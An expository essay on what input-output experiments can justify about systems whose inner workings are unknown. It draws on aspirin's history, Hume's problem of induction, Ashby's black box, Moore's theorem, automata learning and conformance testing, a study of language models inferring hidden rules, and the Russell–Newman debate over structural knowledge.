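# Justified inference about systems whose inner workings are unknown

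## Knowing what a thing does without knowing how it works

People often have good reason to believe something about a drug, an animal, a machine or an AI model without knowing how it works inside. Aspirin is one example. *Novel Applications of NSAIDs* recounts that Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German firm Bayer, made a pure sample in August 1897. Heinrich Dreser, who directed research there, found in animal tests that it lowered fever, dulled pain and reduced inflammation, and Bayer put it on sale in 1899. By 1971, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, doctors prescribed aspirin more than any other drug in the world, but no one understood exactly how it worked. That year, the pharmacologist John Vane proposed in *Inhibition of prostaglandin synthesis as a mechanism of action for aspirin-like drugs* that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, hormone-like substances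 that play a part in pain, fever and inflammation.

What could those doctors rightly claim in the meantime? Clearly something, and clearly not everything. Saying where the line ran takes a few definitions.

A *black box* is a system that someone studies only through its inputs and outputs. Its *behaviour* is the outputs it gives, or would give, in response to its possible inputs, so nobody ever sees more than part of it. Its *mechanism* is its parts and the way they interact to produce the behaviour. Pharmacologists speak of a "mechanism of action", which *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* (Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues, 2024) defines as the specific process by which a product brings about its intended effect.

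The black box in this case was the patient. The doctor at the bedside could observe the tablet given and the temperature that followed, but could not see the process between them, just as an observer could not see inside the sealed device that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby later made famous. The tablet's structure was already known. Wood (2015) notes in *From plant extract to molecular panacea* that chemists had an accurate structure for acetylsalicylic acid by 1869, thirty years before anyone could buy it.

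A *warranted claim* is one that the evidence and the stated assumptions give good reason to believe, though it can still be false. A claim can also be true without being warranted. For example, a doctor who guessed in 1930 that aspirin blocks an enzyme would have been right by luck.

The history of aspirin shows that a claim can be justified even when the theory behind it is poor. In 1763 the English clergyman Edward Stone reported that powdered willow bark cured fevers. According to Wood, he tried it because it tasted as bitter as Peruvian bark, the source of quinine, and because willows grow in wet ground, which fit a maxim that remedies lie near the causes of disease. Both reasons were weak, and the analogy with Peruvian bark was wrong about the mechanism, since quinine kills the malaria parasite while the salicylates in willow only reduce the fever. Stone's notes supported his claim much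 better than his theory did. He gave the powder to about fifty people over five years and recorded what happened, including the few whose fever returned every fourth day and who recovered only partly.

### Six kinds of claim

Here are six kinds of claims about a black box, ordered roughly by how much it takes to justify them, each with an example sentence about aspirin on an imaginary hospital ward.

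1. What the system has done: "The feverish patients who took aspirin here last winter cooled within a few hours."
2. How often it will do it under the same conditions: "With patients like these and the same dose, about the same share of fevers will fall next winter."
3. What an intervention causes: "These patients cooled because they took aspirin, and would have stayed hot for longer without it."
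4. What it will do under new conditions: "Aspirin will do for pregnant women what it did for the patients on this ward."
5. What it will do on every possible input: "At no dose, in no patient and alongside no other drug does aspirin cause bleeding."
6. What is inside it: "Aspirin cools a patient by stopping an enzyme from making prostaglandins."

The sentence about last winter is a report, so honest notes and a working thermometer are enough to support it. A claim about next winter also depends on the patients, the tablets and the illnesses going round staying roughly as they were.

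Saying that a fever ended because of the treatment requires yet another kind of evidence. Fevers end on their own, and people tend to send for a doctor when they feel worst, so some of those patients would have cooled that night on sugar pills. An *intervention* means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take, and a claim about its effect compares what happened with what would have happened without it. Stone saw part of the difficulty. He pointed out that his patients were taking no other medicine and that nobody had bled them or made them vomit beforehand, which rules out some other explanations. But he had no untreated patients to compare them with, so his fifty cases do not show how many of the fevers would have passed anyway. Randomised trials provide this comparison by choosing by lot who gets the drug.

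Applying what is known about a system to new conditions requires either a reason to think that the differences do not matter or new data. The use of aspirin in pregnancy shows how much work this can take. Doctors have used low doses against pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, since a 1979 report. Cadavid (2017), in *Aspirin*, describes the trials that followed. Some found a slight benefit and others none, and a review of 46 trials with 32,891 women estimated a 17% reduction in risk, a figure no one could have inferred from aspirin's decades of success with headaches.

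The sentence about every dose and every patient is the easiest of the six to refute, because a single haemorrhage would disprove it no matter how many patients had taken aspirin safely. *Advances in Our Understanding of “Resistance” to Antiplatelet Agents* describes how Lawrence Craven, an early advocate of aspirin for the heart, reported before anyone knew the mechanism that the drug might prevent coronary thrombosis and stroke, and might also cause bleeding.

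Vane needed a different kind of observation to find the enzyme, because no number of temperature charts would have revealed it. *John R. Vane*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Prize, describes the assay his group had developed, which measured hormones as an isolated organ released them.

The order is only rough. By the mid-1970s biochemists had good evidence about the enzyme, but nobody has ever tried aspirin on every patient at every dose, so the claim about how aspirin works was the easier of the last two to support. A claim about cause can also be better supported than a claim about frequency, if the evidence comes from a careful experiment on an unusual group of people.

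A careful doctor in 1960 could claim quite a lot about aspirin. The enormous record of repeated use supported a forecast for similar patients, and Dreser's animal tests, which involved deliberately giving the drug and watching the result, were some evidence that aspirin itself caused the effects. Craven's "might" was about as strong a claim about strokes as the evidence supported until the large trials. The doctor could claim nothing about the mechanism, but this did not undermine the other claims. Simon and colleagues conclude, from the many drugs whose precise mechanism is unknown, that knowing the mechanism is desirable but not necessary for an effective treatment. Paracetamol is another of their examples, and its package insert still states that its precise mechanism is unknown.

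### Hume and the next loaf of bread

Even the modest forecast for next winter goes beyond the ward's notes. The Scottish philosopher David Hume illustrated this kind of inference with bread in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*. People can see and feel a loaf's colour, weight and consistency, but they can't perceive the "secret powers" that let it nourish a human body. Yet those who have eaten bread confidently expect the next loaf that looks and feels the same to nourish them too. Hume asked what argument leads them from the loaves they have eaten to the one they have not, and he thought only two kinds of argument were possible.

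Logic cannot prove that a thing will go on behaving as it has, because a proof would have to show that the opposite is contradictory, and it isn't. One can imagine without contradiction something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Experience cannot justify the expectation either. Inferring that such expectations will keep working out because they have so far assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the very thing in question. So no record of behaviour, however long, entails the next case.

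Hume wrote that, as someone who had to act, he was quite satisfied with relying on past experience, but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation for it. He observed that nobody expects all eggs to taste the same just because they look alike, and that people come to rely on an effect only after a long run of uniform trials. But he could not find the reasoning that draws from a hundred similar cases a conclusion that one of them would not support.

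So every inference about a black box combines observed cases with an assumption that links them to unobserved ones. On the ward, the assumption is that next winter's patients, tablets and illnesses will be like last winter's in whatever respects matter to a fever. Without that assumption, the notes support no claim about next winter, and if it is doubtful, so is the forecast, however many notes there are. Two doctors with identical notes can therefore be justified in making different claims if only one of them has checked the new tablets.

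Hume showed that experience cannot support the general assumption that nature stays regular, because any argument from experience already relies on it. Local versions of the assumption can still be checked. A chemist can assay a sample from the new batch, and a doctor can look up whether this year's patients are older or sicker. These checks rely on further regularities, so they do not answer Hume, but they do separate good inferences from bad ones, which his doubt cannot do because it applies equally to every inference.

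The phrase "in whatever respects matter" is the difficult part. Hume asked who could give the ultimate reason why bread feeds a man and not a lion or a tiger. Someone who has only watched people eat can't tell from those observations which differences between eaters will matter. This is the main drawback of not knowing the mechanism, and it is small while conditions stay the same but grows the more they change.

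### Two rules for one series

A second difficulty is that even someone who is sure the future will resemble the past has to decide which past pattern will continue.

The series 1, 2, 4 could come from doubling each number, which makes the next number 8, or from adding 1, then 2, then 3, which makes it 7. This is an example of *underdetermination*, where the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses.

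One more number would decide between these two. Suppose that it is 8, so that the adding rule is dead. Doubling still does not have the field to itself. The doubling rule gives $2^{n-1}$ as the $n$th number. Now add a second piece to it:

$$2^{n-1} + c\,(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$$

For each of the first four numbers, one of the brackets is zero, so the second piece is zero and the formula gives 1, 2, 4, 8 for any value of $c$. At the fifth number, the second piece equals $24c$, so the series continues with 16 if $c = 0$, with 17 if $c = 1/24$, and with any other number for some other choice of $c$. Similarly, after a thousand numbers, a formula with a thousand brackets can give any next number.

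Most people will still say 16, and they may have good grounds. If the numbers count cells in a dividing culture, what biologists know about other cultures favours doubling. If the numbers have no known source, people can rely only on a preference for simple rules. Either way, the grounds are part of the linking assumption rather than the four numbers, and they need their own support.

Stone's notes have the same problem. Fifty recoveries fit both the hypothesis that willow powder ends fevers and the hypothesis that most fevers end within the time that Stone kept watch. The two hypotheses predict different outcomes for patients who get no powder, so comparing treated and untreated patients would tell them apart. Hypotheses about how the powder works are harder to rule out, because very different chemistry can lead to the same fall in temperature. Seven years after proposing his theory, Vane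 (1978), in *The mode of action of aspirin-like drugs*, called it "monumentally secure" and complained that M. J. H. Smith was still nibbling at its edges.

### What a mechanism changes

Later work has not overturned Vane's central finding but has shown it to be incomplete. Cadavid writes that blocking prostaglandins does not by itself account for all of aspirin's effects on inflammation, and she describes another route, discovered later, by which the drug triggers the production of substances that reduce inflammation. Simon and colleagues count at least five biochemical pathways that aspirin can affect and call its mechanism "still unclear". Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt*, uses aspirin as an example of "answers first, explanations later" and dates the explanation to 1995, not 1971. The two dates are compatible because knowledge of how something works comes in degrees, and how much one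 needs depends on the claim one wants to make.

Would a complete account of how aspirin works solve Hume's problem of induction? Part of that account is known in some detail. Aspirin attaches a small chemical group to cyclooxygenase-1 (COX-1), an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. The altered enzyme can no longer help to make thromboxane, which causes platelets to clump. Platelets cannot make new enzyme, so the effect lasts as long as the platelet does. From this a doctor can infer why a small daily dose has a lasting effect on clotting, which a record of cured headaches would never have suggested.

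But each link in the chain is a summary of how some part has behaved so far. Biochemists learned by observation that COX-1 reacts with aspirin. The inference to tomorrow's patient assumes that the enzyme will keep doing so. Hume had already noticed that a thing's hidden nature might change without any change in its appearance, and he wrote that the best explanation in natural philosophy "only staves off our ignorance a little longer".

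Knowing the parts is still useful. The enzyme has been studied in test tubes, with other drugs and in other tissues, so the assumption about it rests on far more evidence than one ward's notes. A doctor who knows the parts also has some idea which differences between patients matter. But the inference now also assumes that the list of parts is long enough. Simon and colleagues give the example of a tablet that blocks its enzyme as it should but fails to relieve a headache because the headache had another cause.

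Wood describes a more harmful case. Aspirin can make the stomach bleed. The stomach lining contains the enzyme COX-1, while inflamed tissue produces a related enzyme, COX-2, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 ought to relieve pain and spare the stomach. Chemists designed such drugs around a cleft in COX-2 that let them block it without blocking COX-1. Patients' stomachs tolerated the drugs better, but heart attacks and strokes increased, and most of the drugs came off the market. It seems that the cells lining blood vessels use COX-2 to make a substance that prevents clots, while platelets use COX-1 to make one that promotes them, so blocking only COX-2 upsets the balance. The reasoning about the stomach was sound, but it didn't account for the drugs' effects on blood vessels.

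## What experiments on inputs and outputs can settle

The chemists who designed COX-2 drugs had an incomplete list of the system's parts. Suppose an experimenter has no list at all but can test the system for as long as they like. How much can they learn about its inner workings?

Ashby took up this question in *The Black Box*, a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The problem came from electrical engineering. If a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, for example, someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth repairing. Ashby thought a child working out a door handle had the same problem, as did a psychologist watching a rat in a maze.

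### Ashby's box

The experimenter first has to choose the inputs and outputs, because there are indefinitely many ways to act on a real object and to observe it. Ashby pictured the inputs as levers and the outputs as dials. The experimenter moves the levers, reads the dials and writes down both at each step, and Ashby called this record a *protocol*. In his example the lever has two positions, α and β, and the dial has four readings, f, g, h and j. Here are 17 steps, in order from left to right:

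| Lever | α | α | α | α | α | β | β | β | α | α | β | α | β | β | α | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | g | j | f | f | f | f | h | h | h | j | f | h | j | f | h | j | f |

At the first step the lever was at α and the dial read g, and the next reading was j. The 17 steps contain 16 such transitions, and sorting them by lever position and dial reading gives a table of what comes next:

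| Lever | from f | from g | from h | from j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

The table is possible only because the same situation always led to the same result. For instance, the combination of α and h came up three times, and j followed each time. If j had followed twice and f once, Ashby would have suggested looking for a variable that the experimenter had left out, as when a chemist's results make no sense until he accounts for traces of chloride. If that failed, the experimenter could settle for predicting averages.

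One cell is empty because the dial showed g only at the start, and nothing in the table leads back to it. Ashby called such states inaccessible. One of his examples is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. Another is an animal that learns, since it can't return to its untrained state. A psychologist can use a new, untrained rat instead, but must then assume that the two rats are alike.

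Ashby concluded that everything an experimenter can learn from a box with given inputs and outputs comes from rearranging the protocol (the record of those inputs and outputs), "all that, and nothing more". The finished table of transitions identifies the machine only "up to an isomorphism". Any machine whose states match the table's one for one, with the same transitions between them, fits equally well, whatever its states are physically.

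His best illustration is a pair of devices. In the mechanical one, the experimenter turns an axle, which is connected through a spring to a heavy wheel. The wheel dips into a trough of liquid that slows it down, and a dial shows how far it has turned. In the electrical one, the experimenter sets a voltage across a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in series, and a meter shows how much charge has passed. Both devices obey an equation of the same form, with input $w$ and output $z$:

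$$a\frac{d^2z}{dt^2} + b\frac{dz}{dt} + cz = w$$

The coil corresponds to the wheel's inertia, the resistor to the liquid's friction, and the capacitor to the spring. With suitable values, and if both devices start from rest, they give exactly the same output for any sequence of inputs. If someone covers the middle of each device, no number of tests on the dials will show which is which.

The two devices are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that no permitted test gives different results on them. This depends on which tests are permitted, because anyone who could put an ear to the covers would probably hear the liquid. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) gives the example of a Geiger counter, which typically shows the same reading one metre from a cobalt source as two metres from a caesium source four times as active. An observer with only the counter cannot tell the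 two cases apart, but one who can also measure distance might.

Even a complete table of a system's inputs and outputs doesn't determine its internal wiring. Ashby cites Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many different networks of relays can produce any given behaviour. He also points out that testing a radio electrically gives a different diagram of connections from testing it mechanically, since an insulator can hold two parts firmly together without passing current between them. Structural realists in the philosophy of science similarly hold that physics can discover the relations between things but not the natures of the things themselves.

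### Moore's theorem

In Ashby's example, the dial shows everything about the machine that affects its next step. Most machines have memory that doesn't show on any dial. A *finite state machine* is a simple model of such a machine. It has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the latest input together determine its output and next state. The experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs.

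In 1956 Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine of this type. As Fields quotes the theorem, for any machine and any experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, even though some further experiment would tell them apart.

No finite experiment can distinguish a machine $M$ from every other machine. Suppose the longest run in the experiment has $n$ inputs. A second machine can count its inputs, giving the same outputs as $M$ for the first $n$ inputs and a different output from $M$ for every later one. The experiment cannot distinguish the two machines, although a run with one more input would. The second machine is still finite, because it needs only a copy of each of $M$'s states for each value of the counter from 0 to $n$.

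Suppose a box has one button and one lamp, and the lamp has stayed dark through 1,000 presses. A machine with a single state, whose lamp never lights, fits this record. So does a machine with 1,001 states, whose lamp lights on press 1,001. If the lamp stayed dark through a longer experiment, that would rule out the second machine but not a similar one with enough states.

This is the problem of the number series again, where a formula with enough brackets could continue any series in any way. According to Fields, an experiment can show that a machine has *at least* a certain number of states, because states that respond differently to the same inputs must be different states. But it cannot show that there are no others. He adds that scientists can still build a model on the states they have found and test it further, but they cannot treat it as complete.

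### What a limit on the number of states buys

Suppose the experimenter knows that a box has at most $m$ states and wants to find out whether it behaves like a known machine with $n$ states. If the two behave differently at all, some sequence of at most $m + n - 1$ inputs will make their outputs differ.

To see why, we can pool the states of both machines and group them by their responses to all sequences of one input, then two, and so on. If making the sequences one input longer splits no group, no further increase will either, because two states that first differ after $k + 1$ inputs lead, after the first input, to two states that first differ after $k$. The $m + n$ states can form at most $m + n$ groups, so at most $m + n - 1$ increases can split a group, and any difference must appear within $m + n - 1$ inputs. The lamp example reaches this limit. A machine with 1,001 states and a machine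 with one state must differ within 1,001 presses if they differ at all, and the counting machine first lights its lamp on press 1,001.

Given the bound, a finite experiment can settle how the box will respond to infinitely many possible sequences of inputs. No number of aspirin patients could support such a claim about every possible input. But by Moore's theorem, the experiment cannot establish the bound itself, which has to come from another source, such as the designer's drawings.

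The experimenter also needs to be able to restart the box, or to have several identical copies, since one run can destroy the evidence that another needs. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes work on Moore's experiments which found that it can be impossible to determine what state a machine started in. This finding led people to compare such machines with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. For example, suppose a machine has states 1, 2 and 3 and buttons A and B. Button A rings a bell only in state 1, button B rings it only in state 3, and either button sends the machine to state 1. If the machine starts in state 2, pressing A gives silence, which leaves 2 and 3 as possibilities, and the press has erased the difference between them. Pressing B first leaves 1 and 2 instead. With two copies in the same starting state, the experimenter could press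 A on one and B on the other, and silence from both would show that they started in state 2.

Trying every sequence up to the limit is impractical for most machines. A better method is the W-method of Vasilevskii and Chow, the classic procedure for *conformance testing*, which checks whether a device behaves as its specification requires. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), a device that passes the W-method's tests and has no more states than the specification must respond correctly to every input sequence, and the number of tests grows only polynomially with the specification's size.

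In each test, the tester restarts the device, enters a sequence that should bring it to a chosen state, and then enters the input to be tested from there. The tester then enters a sequence whose output shows which state the device has reached, as far as the states in the specification can be told apart. If the device passes all such tests, it must have a separate state corresponding to each state of the specification, and by assumption it has no others. Each input from each of those states also leads to the right state. Any longer sequence is made up of such steps, so the device will respond correctly to that too.

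If the device might have extra states, the tester has to put longer sequences in the middle, because an extra state could lie behind any of them. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as

$$O\left(|S|^2\,|I|^{\,e+1}\right)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states in the specification, $|I|$ is the number of possible inputs and $e$ is the number of extra states allowed. For a specification with 10 states and 10 inputs, leaving out constant factors, this comes to 1,000 tests with no extra states, 10,000 with one and 100 million with five.

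No method can avoid this growth in the worst case, as a combination lock shows. Suppose the specification describes a keypad that never opens anything, which takes one state. The real device might be a lock that has a secret six-digit code and resets after any wrong digit. It needs only six states, to track how many correct digits it has received, from zero to five. There are a million possible codes, and each press can complete at most one of them. A tester who presses fewer than a million keys therefore leaves some code untried, and a lock with that code would have behaved exactly like the dead keypad. At one press per second, a million presses take eleven and a half days. A twelve-digit lock has only six more states, but testing it at the same rate would take more than 31,000 years.

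Real electronic devices have far more states than this. One kilobyte of memory can be in $2^{8192}$ different states, a number with 2,467 digits. An engineer who knows that a device contains one kilobyte of memory can bound its number of states, but the bound is too large for exhaustive testing. In practice, it helps to have a reason to think the device is *close* to its specification, so that the engineer needs to allow for only a few extra states. An engineer who suspects sabotage no longer has that reason, since a saboteur could have built in something like the lock.

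### Learning a machine from scratch

A conformance tester starts with a specification. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, builds a model of a machine without one, using two types of query. A *membership query* returns the machine's response to one sequence of inputs. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed model is right and, if it isn't, returns a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the model and the machine differ.

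The algorithm is easy to run by hand on another box with one button and one lamp. This lamp is lit at the start and after every third press, and dark otherwise, but the learner doesn't know this.

The learner asks about zero presses and one press, and finds that the lamp is lit and then dark, so these must be two different states. After two presses the lamp is also dark, so for now the learner treats this as the same state as after one press. That gives a first model with two states, in which the lamp goes out on the first press and stays out.

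An equivalence query brings back a counterexample: after three presses the lamp is lit, but the model has it dark. The learner adds this to its records and finds an inconsistency. The lamp is dark after one press and after two presses, but one more press lights it only in the second case. So the two cases cannot be the same state, and the learner adds a column to its table to tell them apart:

| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
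|---|---|---|
| 0 | lit | dark |
| 1 | dark | dark |
| 2 | dark | lit |
| 3 | lit | dark |
| 4 | dark | dark |

There are now three different rows. The row for three presses matches the row for none, and the row for four matches the row for one. The learner proposes a ring of three states in which each press moves one step around the ring, and this time the equivalence query returns yes.

Only someone who already knows how the box behaves on every sequence could answer the equivalence query. As *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* explains, people who use L* on real black boxes commonly replace this teacher with conformance testing, which again requires a bound on the number of states. In the example, a tester who assumed that the box had no more states than the two-state model would have tried up to two presses, found the lamp dark both times as predicted, and approved the wrong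 model. Allowing for one extra state would have meant trying three presses, which exposes the error. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) calls conformance testing an efficient way to find counterexamples, but the amount of testing still grows exponentially with the number of extra states that the tester allows for.

Even a perfect teacher would not reveal how the box is built, because L* finds the smallest machine with the right behaviour. For machines without a fixed starting state, Calude and colleagues prove that the smallest machine is unique apart from the names of its states, and they construct it by merging all states that no input sequence can tell apart. The real box may contain any number of these duplicate states. Their simplest example has two states, always outputs 0 and never changes state, so it behaves just like a one-state machine. The smallest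 machine is a good summary of the box's behaviour, but it describes the actual parts only if the box has no redundant states.

### Linear systems

The same limit applies to systems that vary continuously, such as Ashby's wheel and circuit. Engineers often describe such a system with the equations

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

Here $u$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $x$ is a list of internal quantities, such as the wheel's position and speed. The matrix $A$ describes how the internal quantities affect each other, $B$ how the input affects them and $C$ how they affect the output. If the system starts from rest, its *transfer function* $C(sI-A)^{-1}B$ contains everything an experiment on inputs and outputs can reveal. It determines, for instance, how much the system amplifies and delays a signal of each frequency.

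Now describe the inside in different coordinates, $z = Tx$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix. The three matrices become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$, and the new transfer function is

$$CT^{-1}\left(sI - TAT^{-1}\right)^{-1}TB = CT^{-1}\,T(sI-A)^{-1}T^{-1}\,TB = C(sI-A)^{-1}B$$

Every $T$ cancels, so the new description makes exactly the same predictions as the old one. *The Black Box* gives a small example of two systems that move in steps and have no input. In the first, the next values of $x$ and $y$ are $x + y$ and $x - y$. In the second, the next values of $u$ and $v$ are $-u - v$ and $-u + v$. Writing $x$ for $v$ and $-y$ for $u$ turns the second system into the first, even though the two look unrelated.

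A feature of a system is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. The entries of $A$ are not identifiable from inputs and outputs alone, because there are infinitely many choices of $T$, each giving different entries. But the eigenvalues of $A$ are identifiable if the model has no superfluous parts. They stay the same under any change of coordinates, and they determine how fast the system settles after a disturbance and at what frequency it oscillates. If the real device also contains a flywheel that touches nothing else, no input-output test will detect it, because it has no effect on the transfer function.

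Knowing the design in advance narrows the possibilities but may leave some open. Suppose an engineer knows that the box contains Ashby's spring, wheel and liquid, and wants to know how heavy the wheel is. Turning the axle and reading the dial gives the ratios of the wheel's inertia and the friction to the spring's stiffness. A device with twice the inertia, stiffness and friction would respond identically, so a longer experiment would not help. Measuring a second output, the force needed to turn the axle, would settle the matter, because the heavier device would need twice as much force.

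### Language models as experimenters

These results concern what an ideal experimenter could infer. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models infer in practice, using black boxes whose rules the researchers knew. One hundred were short programs that turned one list of numbers into another. Another 46 were "formal languages", whose strings of letters follow a rule, such as any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The rest used a formula from economics to decide which of two baskets of goods was worth more, and the language model had to work out the formula's weights and exponent.

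When the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could only look at randomly chosen examples, it stopped improving after about 10, even when the researchers gave it 100. They compared it with Bayesian programs, which start from a large set of possible rules and adjust the probability of each as examples come in. These programs kept improving, but they had an advantage that someone with a truly unknown box would lack, since the researchers assumed that the right rule was in the set.

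Some of GPT-4o's mistakes had little to do with a shortage of data. One program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o proposed that it sorted the list and returned the third smallest. The first example contradicts this, because the list began 97, 53, 5 and the output was 5, while the third smallest number was 51. Human experts reviewed 20 failures for each type of box. They attributed 17 of the 20 failures on programs to overcomplicating the rule in this way, and 16 of the 20 on the economic formula to overlooking information in the examples.

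GPT-4o did better on all three types of box when it could run its own experiments. It started with 10 examples and then had up to 50 rounds in which to try an input or check a guess. It kept improving with more rounds but did not catch up with the Bayesian programs. For the formal languages, part of the reason may be that the model could ask about a string of its own and learn that the box could not produce it. The passive examples were all strings that the box could produce, and such examples can never refute a rule that is too broad.

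But better evidence is only part of the explanation. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same queries and answers as ready-made data, it did worse than when it had made the queries itself. Meta's Llama 3.3 also gained little from that data and learned more from its own experiments. Geng and colleagues conclude that the models benefit from testing and revising their own hypotheses. The comparison doesn't quite isolate this benefit, because the model given ready-made data also lacked the written analysis used to choose the queries. Letting GPT-4o analyse its data freely before querying had its own effect, raising its score from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on formal languages.

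Experimenting did not help with a fourth type of box, a board game with an unknown winning condition. The researchers suspect the queries were too demanding, because the model had to set up a board, choose a move and predict the result. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are poor evidence of what current models can do.

The scoring also raises a difficulty that Ashby would have recognised. For the programs, a second language model compared each answer with the true program and gave up to five points for handling the variables in the same way and up to five for doing so simply. An answer that gave the right output for every possible list could therefore lose points for working differently inside, although no query to the box could have revealed that difference.

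## Knowing relations without knowing natures

Ashby's tests on his two covered devices yielded an equation but did not show which was the wheel and which was the circuit. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that physicists are in much the same position with all matter. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he argued that they can discover certain mathematical features of the world but not its *intrinsic character*, meaning what things are like apart from their relations to other things.

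Russell's argument starts from perception. If different perceptions must have different causes, then when someone hears notes of different pitch, the sounds reaching the ear must also differ in some respect that forms a series matching the series of pitches. The listener can't tell from hearing what that respect is. In the same way, Russell wrote, a physicist may use the difference between blue and red, but not "the blueness of blue". Perception also misses some differences, because different causes can produce perceptions that nobody can tell apart. For example, two glasses of water may look the same although only one carries typhoid.

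What remains is *structure*. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the second system's relation. For example, suppose Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Carl, Carl knows Dora and Dora knows Ann, but no other pair know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other, we get a ring. The drawing has the same structure as the group, though a line of ink is nothing like knowing someone. Ashby's machines were isomorphic in this same sense.

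### Newman's objection

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician who had helped Russell with two chapters of the book, found a serious flaw in this view. Newman (1928) pointed out in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that if people know only the structure of the unperceived world, they can say only that *some* relation arranges its contents in a certain way, which is an almost empty claim.

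Take a spoon, the Moon and a grain of sand. Is there a relation that puts them in a line, with the first before the other two and the second before the third? Russell's logic allows any set of pairs to count as a relation, so these three pairs will do:

$$(\text{spoon, Moon}),\quad (\text{spoon, sand}),\quad (\text{Moon, sand})$$

We can know that this relation exists without examining the objects. Replacing the second pair with (sand, spoon) makes the relation form a ring instead. Three objects make nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and a relation can include or leave out each pair. That gives $2^9 = 512$ relations, with 104 different structures. Any three objects have relations with all 104 structures. So someone who learns only that three things have one of these structures under some relation has learned just that there are three things.

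The claim becomes informative once it specifies the relation. If the relation is "heavier than", the Moon comes first, the spoon second and the sand last, and the order could have been different. But anyone who knows which relation it is knows more than structure.

Russell conceded at once. In a letter of 24 April 1928, printed in Grattan-Guinness (2012), *Logic, Topology and Physics*, he admitted that his statements were "either false or trivial" and that he was somewhat ashamed of having missed the point. He explained that he had not really meant that *nothing* but structure is known, because he had always assumed that the physical world is continuous in space and time with what people perceive. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter, so its exact meaning is open to dispute.

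### Ruling out the trivial relations

Newman considered the objection that Russell meant real relations, and that the list of pairs is not one. A relation is "fictitious" if its pairs have nothing in common except being on the list. Anyone who can describe a structure can name the objects in it, say $a$ for the spoon, $\alpha$ for the Moon and $\beta$ for the sand. Then "has a name from a different alphabet" is not fictitious, and it links the spoon to the other two objects but not those two to each other. Similar methods produce any other structure. Russell would have to exclude such relations as unimportant, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect.

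The philosopher David Lewis later distinguished *natural* properties and relations, which mark real similarities between things, from arbitrary groupings. If the relation has to be natural, the claim about the three objects could be false, since there may be no natural relation that arranges them in a ring. This blocks the proof, but a relation's naturalness is not a fact about its structure, so anyone who replies this way gives up the view that people know only structure. Newman also wanted evidence that there are some structures that no relation of the favoured kind has, and a record of observations does not obviously supply it.

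A different reply is to hold fixed the relations that people can observe and to leave only the others open. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had a method for this. Take a toy theory with two claims: every aspirin tablet blocks cyclooxygenase, and every tablet that blocks cyclooxygenase lowers fever. Now replace the unobservable part with a variable:

"There is a property $X$ such that every aspirin tablet has $X$, and every tablet that has $X$ lowers fever."

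This is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*. It constrains more than the number of tablets, because "aspirin tablet" and "lowers fever" keep their usual meanings. But if every aspirin tablet lowers fever, $X$ can be the property of being an aspirin tablet, and both halves are true. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true whenever aspirin lowers fever, regardless of what happens to the enzyme.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that the same thing happens to theories in general. If a theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, they wrote, its Ramsey sentence follows by logic, provided the world contains the right number of things. Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, found this nearly right and proved that the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a *model* that matches the observable world and contains as many unobservable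 objects as there really are. A model of a theory is a collection of objects and relations that makes the theory true. Given such a model, we can show that the Ramsey sentence is true by pairing the model's unobservable objects with the real ones and copying the relations across, as with the spoon and the Moon.

Ketland's correction concerns theories whose observable consequences are all true but which still don't fit the observable world. His analogy from arithmetic is a theory in which one can prove, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks a certain property, and also that some number has it. Everything the theory implies in purely arithmetical terms is true, but the ordinary numbers alone can't satisfy it.

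The theorem applies to the box whose lamp lights after every third press. The learner's model had three internal states. Its Ramsey sentence requires only that the box contain three things that can be matched to moments so that the lamp is lit at the moments matched to the first. Three screws in the casing meet this requirement if the first is matched to the moments after 0, 3 and 6 presses, the second to those after 1, 4 and 7, and the third to the rest. The sentence is then true, although the screws play no part in lighting the lamp.

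The screws no longer fit if the model is about causes. Suppose that, in the model, the box's current state *makes* the lamp light, so that changing the state would change the lamp. Turning a screw does nothing to the lamp, so the screws are not the states. Newman likewise ended by appealing to causes, proposing that Russell could say something substantial about unperceived events if people directly understand what it is for two such events to be causally next to each other. According to Grattan-Guinness, Russell also wrote in 1948 that the relation ordering space-time must come from experience.

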